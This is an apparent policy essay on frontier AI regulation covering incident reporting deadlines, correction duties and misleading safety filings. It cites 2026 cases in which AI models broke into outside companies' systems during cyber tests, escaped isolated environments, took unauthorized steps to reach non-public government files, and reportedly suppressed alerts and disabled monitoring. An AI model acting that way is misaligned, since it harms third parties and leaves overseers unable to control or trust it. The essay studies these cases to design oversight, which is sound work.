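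Anthropic's incident history would not have helped a regulator judge its competence. The earliest break-ins happened in April, but the company found them only in late July, when it searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own. Until then, Anthropic could truthfully have reported a clean record. Spot checks would probably have failed too. Only six of the runs involved break-ins, so an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one, and would have needed to read more than 15,000 for an even chance. A regulator would have done better to ask whether anyone was monitoring the tests for unexpected outside connections as they ran.

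Meta disclosed its incident on August 5. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave one of Meta's models internet access. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed internal systems at the company it hacked. A letter to Meta published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) questioned how Meta contained its models, detected unusual behavior and authorized tests with reduced safeguards.

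A regulator could have asked Meta the same questions before the test. Documents could have answered the one about authorization, because an approval record should show who allowed the test and what protections that person required. But documents would not have shown that the connection was open. Finding that out required inspecting Irregular's environment, so a reviewer should also have asked whether Meta had the right to inspect it and had ever used that right.

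Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. In one case, the fictional target again had a real company's name, and the model guessed a password, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. In the other two, it found login details in public online repositories. Google said the model stopped hacking in all three cases, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*.

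Written evidence would have revealed part of this fault, because a reviewer with a list of the fictional companies could have looked up each name. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had believed no real organization used one of these names. But the list would not have shown that the test machines were online. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July, about two months after they happened. This suggests that Google was not checking the logs itself, and a reviewer could have asked who was checking them.

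A regulator that examined these developers one at a time could easily have missed that they shared an evaluator, Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) described Irregular as a startup that top AI labs trusted, so it would have looked reassuring on paper. An agency that collected every developer's list of subcontractors could have inspected Irregular once and found a fault that affected all the developers. It could also have demanded a full count of the incidents, which Irregular's public account omitted, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

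The FRONTIER Act could create the same weakness. If one IVO assessed most of the very large developers, an error in its methods would affect them all. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report each year on the number and capacity of IVOs, but its licensing provisions don't limit one organization's share of the work.

In the breach that prompted Anthropic's search, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. A simple connection check, such as trying to load a web page from inside that environment, might have revealed no problem. The reviewer would have needed to ask what would happen if the isolation failed, including whether there was a second barrier and how quickly staff could stop the test.

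### Judging competence without an agreed standard

Opponents can object, as they can to licensing models, that there is no agreed standard for competent frontier development. Without one, officials might reward impressive credentials and polished documents, or force every company to copy one company's methods.

A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by testing whether a developer follows its own framework. If a company has promised to test each model for help with biological weapons before release, an examiner can check whether it did without deciding whether the test was the best available. Failures matter because a company that cannot carry out its own plan would probably struggle with a better one. Illinois's audits will largely test developers against their own frameworks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as part of a shift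 from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

This approach rewards companies for promising little. The FRONTIER Act would partly correct this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks. But neither the federal bill nor the engrossed Illinois text expressly requires a framework to explain how a developer contains its models during outside tests. In the spring of 2026, an auditor might have found a company in full compliance with a framework that left this out while the company's models were attacking third parties' computers.

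For much of a developer's work, though, suitable standards already exist. The incidents at Irregular involved an open internet connection, names that matched real companies and logs that people read too late. Ordinary computer security already has practices for controlling connections and monitoring logs. Applying them to AI tests still takes judgment, because Irregular maintains that models need internet access for a full test of their hacking skills, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. A regulator could allow internet access but require the developer to decide in advance which outside systems a model may reach, block the rest and monitor the traffic.

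Where no standard exists, a regulator could borrow the idea of the nuclear simulator. It could plant a dangerous capability or hidden goal in a model, give the model to a developer's evaluation team, and see whether the team finds it. Researchers at Anthropic tried something similar in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what it was. Three succeeded. The fourth could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, so an examiner would have to make sure that a poor result reflected a lack of skill rather than limited access.

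## The duty to update and correct filings

A regulator judges a developer from documents that describe the company and its models on a particular date. Later, owners sell shares, managers leave, engineers retrain the models, and people find mistakes in old tests. A registration or licensing law therefore has to specify when a developer must amend its filings.

A duty to update covers filings that were true when the developer made them but no longer are. If a developer names its head of security and she leaves six months later, it has to send a new name. A duty to correct covers filings that were wrong from the start. For example, a developer might report that a model did badly on a test of biological-weapons knowledge, then discover that a software fault had cut off the model's answers.

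American securities law shows why a statute should mention both the duty to correct and the duty to update. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted that a company must correct a past statement if it later learns that the statement was untrue when made. But the court refused to make companies update forecasts that later events had made inaccurate. Other federal courts have recognized a limited duty to update, so a company's obligations can depend on where an investor sues.

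In AI filings, updates are hard to distinguish from corrections. Suppose a developer reports that its model cannot find serious software flaws, and a year later users get it to do so by giving it better tools. The test score in the filing is still accurate, but the conclusion was arguably wrong all along, because the model had the ability and the testers failed to bring it out. Different legal deadlines for updates and corrections would lead to disputes about which one applied, so the same deadline should cover both.

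### When the clock starts

The simplest deadline runs from the event that makes a filing inaccurate. The FCC's Rule 1.65, *Substantial and significant changes in information furnished by applicants to the Commission*, gives an applicant 30 days to amend an application once it is no longer "substantially accurate and complete in all significant respects". The rule does not mention what the applicant knew, but the FCC can excuse a late amendment for good cause.

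Under other rules, the deadline runs from the day the filer learns of the facts that must be reported. American stockbrokers register through Form U4, which asks about matters such as criminal charges and customer complaints. FINRA's by-laws require an amendment within 30 days of learning the facts that make it necessary. If those facts legally disqualify the broker, the amendment is due within ten days of the disqualification itself.

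The nuclear rule is narrower still. Under the NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), also known as 10 CFR 50.9, a licensee has two working days to report information with a significant implication for public safety or national security. But it breaks this rule only if it has itself identified the information as significant. An engineer who sees an alarming result and misjudges it does not start the clock. (A 2025 executive order told the NRC to overhaul its regulations, so this wording may not last.)

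A deadline that starts when a company learns of a problem is fair to companies that make honest mistakes, but it also rewards companies for not looking for problems. American health-privacy law addresses this by treating a data breach as discovered on the first day that the organization knew of it or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". The organization must then notify the people affected within 60 days. But the parties may spend years arguing about when a diligent organization would have noticed the breach.

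New York's incident rule and Britain's rule on inaccurate information fall between these approaches. Under both, a company's time to act starts when it has facts that reasonably suggest a problem, even if it has not firmly concluded that one exists. Neither rule expressly covers facts the company never collected.

Some rules also require a company to file before anything has changed. Under the space-launch rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a licensee is responsible for the accuracy of its application for the whole term of the license (14 CFR 450.211). A launch company that wants to change a safety procedure must apply to modify its license. In 2024 the FAA proposed fines of $633,009 against SpaceX, partly for using a new control room while its request to revise the relevant plan was still pending. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the two-week notification period starts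 when a model meets the computing threshold or when it becomes known that the model will, whichever comes first. Developers reserve computing power long before a large training run, so they can often tell in advance that a model will meet the threshold.

| Rule | What triggers it | When the clock starts | Time allowed | How long the duty lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC rule 1.65 | A pending application is no longer accurate in significant respects | The change | 30 days | Until the decision is final, including any appeal |
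| Form U4 (brokers) | A reported fact changes | Learning of it; for a disqualification, the event | 30 days; 10 for a disqualification | While the broker is registered |
| 10 CFR 50.9 (nuclear) | Information with significant safety or security implications | The licensee identifies it as significant | 2 working days | While the company holds or seeks a license |
| SUP 15.6 (UK finance) | Information given to the FCA is or may be wrong, or has materially changed | Awareness, or information that reasonably suggests it | Immediately | While the firm is authorized |
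| 14 CFR 450.211 (space launch) | A safety statement in the application would stop being accurate | Before the licensee acts on the change | No number of days | The whole license term |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | A model meets the computing threshold | Meeting it, or knowing that the model will | 2 weeks | One notification per model |
| New York disclosure statement | Two years pass, the model changes owner, or reported information materially changes | The earliest of these | None stated | While the developer operates in the state |
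| New York framework | The developer materially modifies it | The modification | 30 days | While the developer must have a framework |
| New York incident report | A critical safety incident | Determining that it happened, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Ends with the first report |
| California incident report | A critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days | Ends with the first report |

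Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* calls New York's 72 hours a marked departure from California's law.

### What the filer must send

The FCA's rule, SUP 15.6, requires the most detailed notice. A British firm must say which information is or may be wrong, explain why it supplied that information, and give the correct version. If it doesn't have the correct version yet, it must send the notice anyway and supply the correction as soon as possible. The explanation helps the regulator tell a typing error from a failure in the firm's testing or management.

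New York requires less. An incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Under the Act, a developer who later learns more "may file an amended report". Correction is therefore optional, even though this is the filing most likely to need it, because a report written within three days of an incident will often contain mistakes.

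A developer that warns the police about a life-threatening incident within 24 hours must still file the 72-hour report with the state, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, has companies report incidents in stages so that they can report early, before they know all the facts. The first report is due two to 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved, depending on the type of harm. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

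### Gaps in New York's renewal rule

Section 1428, as published by the New York State Senate, requires a developer to renew its disclosure statement after a material change but doesn't specify how soon. A strict reading makes the deadline immediate, because no large developer may operate a frontier model without a "current" statement, and a statement stops being current when its contents materially change. A developer that replaced its main contact on a Friday evening could be out of compliance before Monday. DIGIT could prevent this by setting a short grace period in its rules.

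What counts as a transfer is also unclear. The Act refers to ownership "of the frontier model", so selling a model to another company would count, but selling shares in the developer would not. A share sale would require renewal only if it materially changed the information on file, for example by adding an owner above the 5% threshold. By comparison, the rules in FCC (2012) let some wireless licensees complete a transfer without advance approval if they gave notice within 30 days of completing it and updated their ownership information.

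The framework rule sets a precise deadline for publishing changes but lets a developer make them first. A company could weaken a safeguard on March 1 and publish the new framework, with its justification, on March 31. If it released a model between those dates, the transparency report would have to describe its risk assessments and the other steps it took under the framework, so some of the change might become public sooner. The FAA's approach would require the developer to apply before making the change, but it depends on a regulator with the power to approve safety procedures, and DIGIT does not have that power.

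Broadcasting has a different gap, because Rule 1.65 applies only while an application is pending. The FCC treats an application as pending until no one can ask the agency or a court to review the decision. After that, station owners must still report any adverse finding bearing on their character, but only once a year. They must report a finding even if it is under appeal, and must make "diligent, good faith efforts" to learn of such findings. Annual reporting suits court judgments, which are public anyway, but it would be far too slow for a developer that had found its safety tests to be faulty.

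### The Medicare portal

A 2026 incident shows how much depends on how the deadline for correcting a filing is measured. On June 18, an experimental OpenAI model gained access to non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the Australian government agency Services Australia. OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (News, 2026) reports that when the model had trouble getting the figures, it took unauthorized steps to reach more material. The website holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had opened patient records.

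OpenAI discovered the breach only when it searched its earlier training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12, according to government papers described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia. That was 84 days after the breach, as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* calculated, and 29 days after the latest date on which OpenAI could have learned of it. (The first count combines an American date with an Australian one. On Australian dates alone it is 83 days.)

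The table below applies the time limits from different rules to these dates. The resulting deadlines are hypothetical, based only on each rule's timing and not on whether its other conditions would be met. They do not imply that OpenAI broke any of these rules.

| Type of clock | Model for it | Deadline | Actual notice on September 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days from the event | FCC rule 1.65 | July 18 | 54 days late |
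| Immediately on awareness | SUP 15.6 | August 12 | 29 days late |
| 2 working days from identifying it as significant | 10 CFR 50.9 | August 14 | 27 days late |
| 72 hours from reasonable belief | New York incident rule | August 15 | 26 days late |
| 60 days from when a diligent company would have known, assumed here to be June 25 | US health-privacy law | August 24 | 17 days late |
| 15 days from discovery | California incident rule | August 27 | 14 days late |
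| 30 days from learning the facts | Form U4 | September 11 | 1 day early |

The broker rule would have allowed the delay that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called "way too long". The nuclear deadline is based on the assumption that OpenAI recognized the breach as significant on August 12. If its staff had considered it minor until September, the notice might have been on time. The FCC's deadline would have passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report, so the rule would have penalized poor monitoring rather than the slow response.

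Even if New York's Act had been in force, it probably would not have required a report, because nobody was hurt. The Act's category for models that deceive their developer doesn't require an injury, but it does require evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk. A report to New York would not have gone automatically to Australia. DIGIT may pass reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase the Act doesn't define.

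ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". This argument has some merit, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But Services Australia needed very few facts to protect itself. The portal had a flaw that let an outsider run commands on the server without a password. After confirming the flaw, the agency took the portal offline on September 15, five days after OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had written on August 15 and the agency had moved at the same pace, the portal would have been offline by about August 20, 26 days sooner. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it during those 26 days.

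OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later accepted this reasoning. He told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform even with partial information", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

The case also shows why corrections should be compulsory. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. A briefing for the responsible minister on September 18 repeated this. But the company's public statement ten days later, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but for at least part of that time officials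 were relying on an incorrect description. The error mattered for security because stolen credentials can let an intruder return.

### Why AI filings go out of date

A frontier model can change several times in a few months. Developers retrain it, connect it to new tools, let it work longer on each problem and adjust the filters that block dangerous requests. Any of these changes can make earlier safety test results misleading.

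New York requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model. But the Act requires each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so the company in effect decides when a new report is due. One company might count adding a web-browsing tool as substantial, while another might count only further training.

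Nuclear regulators have a more exact method for equipment that changes constantly. Under another NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.59, a plant's owner can make many changes without permission if a written evaluation shows that they meet its criteria. One criterion is that a change may not cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident the owner has already analyzed. The owner keeps the evaluations and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. An AI agency could write similar criteria, but it would find a "minimal" increase much harder to measure without agreed methods for estimating a model's risk.

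Test results can become outdated even when the model stays the same. Researchers find better ways to draw out its abilities, and a benchmark loses value once its answers leak onto the internet. The European code of practice requires companies to update a model report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that new information has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. It also generally requires an update every six months for a company's most capable models. With a fixed interval, nobody has to prove when the company should have noticed the problem.

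Filings would stay accurate for longer if developers described tests more precisely. A claim that a model cannot help build a biological weapon may become false without warning, but a report that a particular version scored 22% on a named test in May, using certain tools and with its safeguards off, remains true. The regulator can also see that the test did not cover a version released in August. Developers should still state their conclusions, because the regulator can't tell from a list of old scores whether the model is safe to use now.

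One discovery can also undermine several filings. Suppose a developer learns that test machines it had described as isolated were connected to the internet, as happened at Irregular in 2026. The models might have looked up answers, so the scores in several transparency reports would be suspect. The company's quarterly summary might have understated the risks of internal use, and its framework might describe a protection that did not work. An incident report might also be due. Each document has its own deadline, and the developer may have sent versions to New York, California and Brussels.

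Without a general duty to correct filings, some of those errors could last for months. If the company filed its second-quarter summary in New York on July 30 and discovered the fault on August 12, its next summary would not be due until October 30. No provision expressly requires the company to amend the earlier summary.

A single correction notice would work better than separate amendments. The developer would describe the discovery once, list every filing it affects and say when it will send revised versions. New York already does something similar for incident reports by letting a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, if DIGIT has designated that rule as at least roughly equivalent and the developer sends the state a copy. The same arrangement could cover corrections to risk assessments.

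### A workable list of triggers

The table below lists triggers and deadlines that an AI law could use. Deadlines are shortest where an early warning could prevent harm, and longer for routine information.

| Trigger | Deadline | What the developer sends |
|---|---|---|
| An incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury, or a model that is still active in someone else's system | 24 hours from reasonable belief | A warning to the affected organization and the relevant authority |
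| A model enters an outside system without permission, escapes its controls, or has its weights stolen, whether or not anyone is hurt | 72 hours from reasonable belief | A first notice to the regulator and any affected organization |
| A mistake or new finding that could change the conclusion of a safety assessment | 5 working days from reasonable belief | One correction notice listing every affected filing; revised versions within 30 days |
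| A decision to weaken a safeguard described in the framework | Before the change takes effect | The new text and the reasons for it |
| A change of controlling owner, director or holder of a key safety post | 10 working days from the change | An amended disclosure statement |
| A change to an emergency contact | 2 working days from the change | The new details |
| Other changes and minor errors | The end of the quarter | A single list |

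The deadlines for reporting changes in ownership, staff and contacts start when the change happens, because a company should know who its directors are. The deadlines for incidents and mistakes start when the developer reasonably believes one has occurred. The law should require developers to check the logs of high-risk tests within a set period, such as a week, so that they can't delay that belief by not looking. A missed check should be a separate violation. In the Medicare breach, a weekly check might have revealed the problem by June 25, and the 72-hour notice would then have been due on June 28.

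That requirement would be costly. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Checking tests as they run should be cheaper than reconstructing months of them afterwards, but a smaller developer might still struggle to pay for it. The law could limit weekly checks to tests in which a model can use hacking tools or reach the internet.

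After a first notice, the developer should have to correct any errors it later finds and report at least every 30 days until it closes the investigation. The duty to correct a model's safety filings should continue as long as anybody uses the model. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw them, so it should keep correcting serious errors for a fixed time after it stops supporting the model. Five years would match how long New York makes developers keep unredacted versions of their documents.

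### Prompt notice or fewer notices

Broad triggers and short deadlines can produce more reports than a regulator can read. American banks and other financial businesses, for example, must report suspicious transactions, and they filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) shows how large fines for failing to report can lead banks to protect themselves by reporting almost everything, which makes it harder for investigators to tell which reports matter.

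There are far fewer frontier developers than banks, but their models can produce many incidents. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents. If each case required a first notice, one update and a final report, DIGIT would receive more than 300 documents from one company.

The Australian incidents suggest how a regulator might separate events that need a notice within 72 hours from those that can wait for the quarterly list. At Services Australia, a model ran commands and wrote files on a government server. At the Victorian health department, agents used an exposed access key, and it is unclear whether they should have been able to see all the material they retrieved. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded what appears to have been public data, and their attempts to get around access controls failed. The first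 case clearly calls for a 72-hour notice. The second probably does too, because the department would want to replace the key. The failed attempts could go in the quarterly list, unless they formed part of a pattern.

A developer that classifies its own cases has an interest in choosing the lowest category. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. The company knew but did not disclose it, later explaining that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. A quarterly list would prevent such omissions without requiring an urgent report on every case. It would also show the regulator how often a supposedly familiar behavior was happening, so that it could ask for details.

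OpenAI has since created its own system for sorting cases, announced on September 16 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that may require telling a third party, go on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. So the incidents most likely to have harmed outsiders have no firm deadline. Tom's Hardware notes that the six cases in the first batch did not include the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had reported to Services Australia six days earlier.

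A slower timetable makes sense for publication. Describing a security flaw before its owner has fixed it could help attackers, and an early public account may unfairly blame a developer, an evaluator or the victim. A confidential notice carries much less of this risk. New York exempts incident reports from its public-records law, so a developer can send an incomplete report without that law making it public. The regulator could let the developer delay publication until the flaw is fixed, but the affected organization should still be notified within the 72 hours.

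Prompt notice also requires somebody to receive it. OpenAI sent its Medicare warning to a mailbox for public tips, which attracted hoaxes and was checked once a day. Staff opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until September 19. An AI regulator should therefore run a staffed emergency line, tell developers which office to contact in each partner country, and send test messages to check how quickly somebody answers.

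## What makes a filing false or misleading

A developer has to correct a filing only if something in it was wrong, and regulators and developers will often disagree about whether it was. New York prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they follow their frameworks. The legislature did not define "materially false or misleading". For the disclosure statement on ownership and contacts, it penalized only "false information". Read literally, that clause covers a trivial mistake in a street address but not an accurate but misleading list of owners.

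A filing can mislead through a false statement of fact, a half-truth, an omission, or an opinion the company does not hold or has no proper basis for.

### Facts, half-truths and omissions

A false statement of fact is the simplest case. If a developer reports that its test machines were offline but they were actually connected to the internet, the report is false even if everyone at the company believed it. Whether the company should pay a penalty for an honest mistake is a separate question about intent.

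A company tells a half-truth when what it says is accurate but leaves out something the reader needs to understand it. If the company doesn't mention the subject at all, that is a pure omission. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to telling them he had dessert. Investors had sued a company for not telling them that a coming limit on sulfur in shipping fuel threatened its oil-storage business. The Court held that the clause at issue in the main securities-fraud rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions.

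A company that says nothing about a subject breaks the law only where another rule requires it to speak. New York and California both specify what a transparency report must contain, so a large developer that left out its risk assessments would break the law even if everything it wrote was true. But both states require only summaries, which always leave something out. A developer that ran ten tests of weapons knowledge and summarized only the eight with reassuring results would be telling a half-truth.

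Redactions are less likely to mislead, because the reader knows that something is missing. New York lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy and security allow.

Regulators that license companies have been stricter about omissions. When a Virginia utility did not disclose evidence of a geological fault at the site of its North Anna nuclear plant, the NRC treated the omission as a "material false statement", and a federal appeals court agreed in 1978. The NRC's 1987 rule requires information to be complete as well as accurate in all material respects.

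The FCC distinguishes misrepresentation from lack of candor. In *Fox River Broadcasting* (1983) it defined misrepresentation as a false statement of fact, and lack of candor as concealment, evasion or another failure to be fully informative. Lack of candor covers companies like RKO, which defended its statements about its parent's bribery as technically correct.

Concealment is different from an open refusal to answer. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and that it refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state, according to the Associated Press'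 *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Even if the state is right, it knows roughly what it is missing, because OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state can ask a court to order the company to produce the details. If OpenAI had described 30 incidents and implied there were no others, officials would have had no reason to ask for the rest.

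### Opinions

Much of what developers report about safety is judgment. The leading American case on when an opinion becomes misleading is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors before a share sale that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and investors sued.

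The Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can still be liable in three situations:

- It does not actually hold the opinion.
- The opinion contains a false fact. For example, a company says it believes its televisions have the sharpest picture because it uses a patented technology, but it has no such technology.
- The company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. A reader of a formal filing would expect a company that calls its conduct lawful to have consulted a lawyer.

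The Court also said companies need not report every doubt. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer questioned it, the company could normally leave out the junior lawyer's view.

A safety regulator should be more cautious about that last point, because the junior employee who disagrees may be the only person who read the test logs. An AI law could require a developer to disclose any written disagreement from staff who worked on an assessment and to explain why it rejected their view.

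Developers often mix opinions with checkable facts. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra*, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". It added that it had gathered more evidence and run further evaluations. The statement about the threshold is an opinion, but an investigator could check whether OpenAI ran the evaluations.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) contains a similar mixture. The company writes that new requirements give it "greater confidence to safely move forward", which would be very hard to disprove. It also claims to monitor all internal deployments that use tools and to cut its research cluster off from the internet. One unmonitored deployment or one open connection would make the corresponding claim false.

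### Which errors matter

Most false-statement rules cover only material errors, meaning those capable of influencing whoever relies on the statement. American law has two main versions of this test.

The test for whether a false statement to officials is material comes from *Kungys v. United States* (1988). The government wanted to revoke Juozas Kungys's citizenship, partly because he had given a false date and place of birth. The Supreme Court asked whether the false statements had a natural tendency to influence the official decision, and did not require the government to prove that officials would have decided differently. But it held that the government had not shown these statements to be material, because nothing indicated that the true date and place would have led officials to facts relevant to his eligibility.

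Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material in securities law if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly changing the "total mix" of information available. For events that may never happen, courts weigh how likely the event is against how large its effects would be.

The investor test is a poor fit for safety filings. The $1 billion in property damage that can make an incident catastrophic under New York's law is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's value at its stock-market listing. Investors would probably care about the lawsuits and reputational damage, but they could reasonably ignore a small chance of such a loss, while a safety regulator could not. The investor test can also excuse a false statement if the truth is already public, but a regulator shouldn't have to compare each filing with news reports to find out which is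 right.

The *Kungys* test suits a safety regulator better, but it has a weakness under a registration law. DIGIT, New York's AI office, cannot turn down a developer or a model, so a developer could argue that its false filing had no official decision to influence. The law should therefore say that official decisions include smaller ones, such as whether to ask a question, inspect a test site or refer a case to the Attorney General.

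That change creates a risk that officials will call every mistake material. The NRC limits this risk by asking whether the information could influence a reasonable agency expert, so one suspicious official's opinion is not enough. An AI regulator could use the same standard and publish examples. A misspelled name would not be material, but naming the wrong outside evaluator could be, since it might stop the regulator from finding a fault that several developers share.

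### Four common safety claims

An accurate benchmark score can still mislead. On a test of dangerous skills, a developer may prefer a low score. It could run the test five times and report only the lowest result. It could also leave the model's safeguards on, so that the score measured the model's refusals rather than its knowledge. To avoid misleading anyone, the developer should report every run and the test conditions.

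"Misalignment risk is low" is an opinion about whether a model will act against its developer's intentions. Under *Omnicare*, the statement would be misleading if the company had done no serious testing, or if its executives privately believed the risk was high. It could also mislead if the company knew its main evidence was unreliable. The Associated Press reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI said in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A developer that knew this could not properly base a claim of low risk on a lack of alerts without mentioning the problem.

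The statement "We followed our framework" sounds like a fact, but it often depends on how the company interprets its own promises. In that way it resembles Omnicare's claim that its contracts were legal. A reader would assume that somebody had compared the promises with what the company did. If nobody had, the statement would be misleading even if the company had kept every promise.

A capability test can mislead if the testers did not try hard to find out what the model can do. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a certain system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A developer that tests it once will probably see it fail, and can truthfully report the failure. An attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. Better tools or further training could also raise the chance of success on each attempt.

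A developer that runs a weak test can accurately report that its model "did not demonstrate" an ability, but many readers will take this to mean that the model lacks the ability.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused the company of violating its own safety framework and therefore California's SB 53, which makes such frameworks binding. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance with those frameworks.

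The dispute began with the model's cybersecurity rating. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the model's safety report, said this was the first launch the company was "treating as High capability in the Cybersecurity domain". OpenAI was therefore "activating the associated safeguards", although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. Sam Altman put it more firmly on X, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

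According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards on models with High cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

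OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report. On OpenAI's reading, the framework required the extra safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this autonomy, so it concluded that the safeguards were unnecessary.

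OpenAI did not have a definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests, which measure related abilities, and on the judgment of internal experts. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. So even if OpenAI's reading was correct, whether it had kept its promise depended on a capability it could not measure directly.

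The accusation that OpenAI misled people is weaker than the accusation that it broke its framework. A reader might take "activating the associated safeguards" to mean all of them, but OpenAI explained its narrower reading in the same safety report. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, explains less, stating that a High rating "requires additional safeguards" and describing measures against misuse by customers, such as training the model to refuse malicious requests. But omitting the other safeguards from a customer guide is not strong evidence of deception.

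Whether OpenAI broke its framework depends on what the original wording meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public finding on the accusation is known. The state's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. It makes claims under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, and its title page does not cite SB 53. No court had ruled on those claims when International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* appeared.

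### How vague promises defeat enforcement

A developer that writes its own rules can also interpret them. If a promise has two plausible meanings, the developer can choose the easier one after it has built the model, and the state then has to prove that reading wrong. A judge may also hesitate to penalize a developer for breaking an unclear rule.

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* explains that both states give a developer 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework. But a company can avoid this procedure by calling the change a clarification. The law could prevent this by requiring that an unclear promise be read as an informed outsider would have read it on the day the company published it. The company could still adopt a narrower meaning, but only for models it released after publishing the change. Courts already apply a similar principle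 to contracts, often reading an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it.

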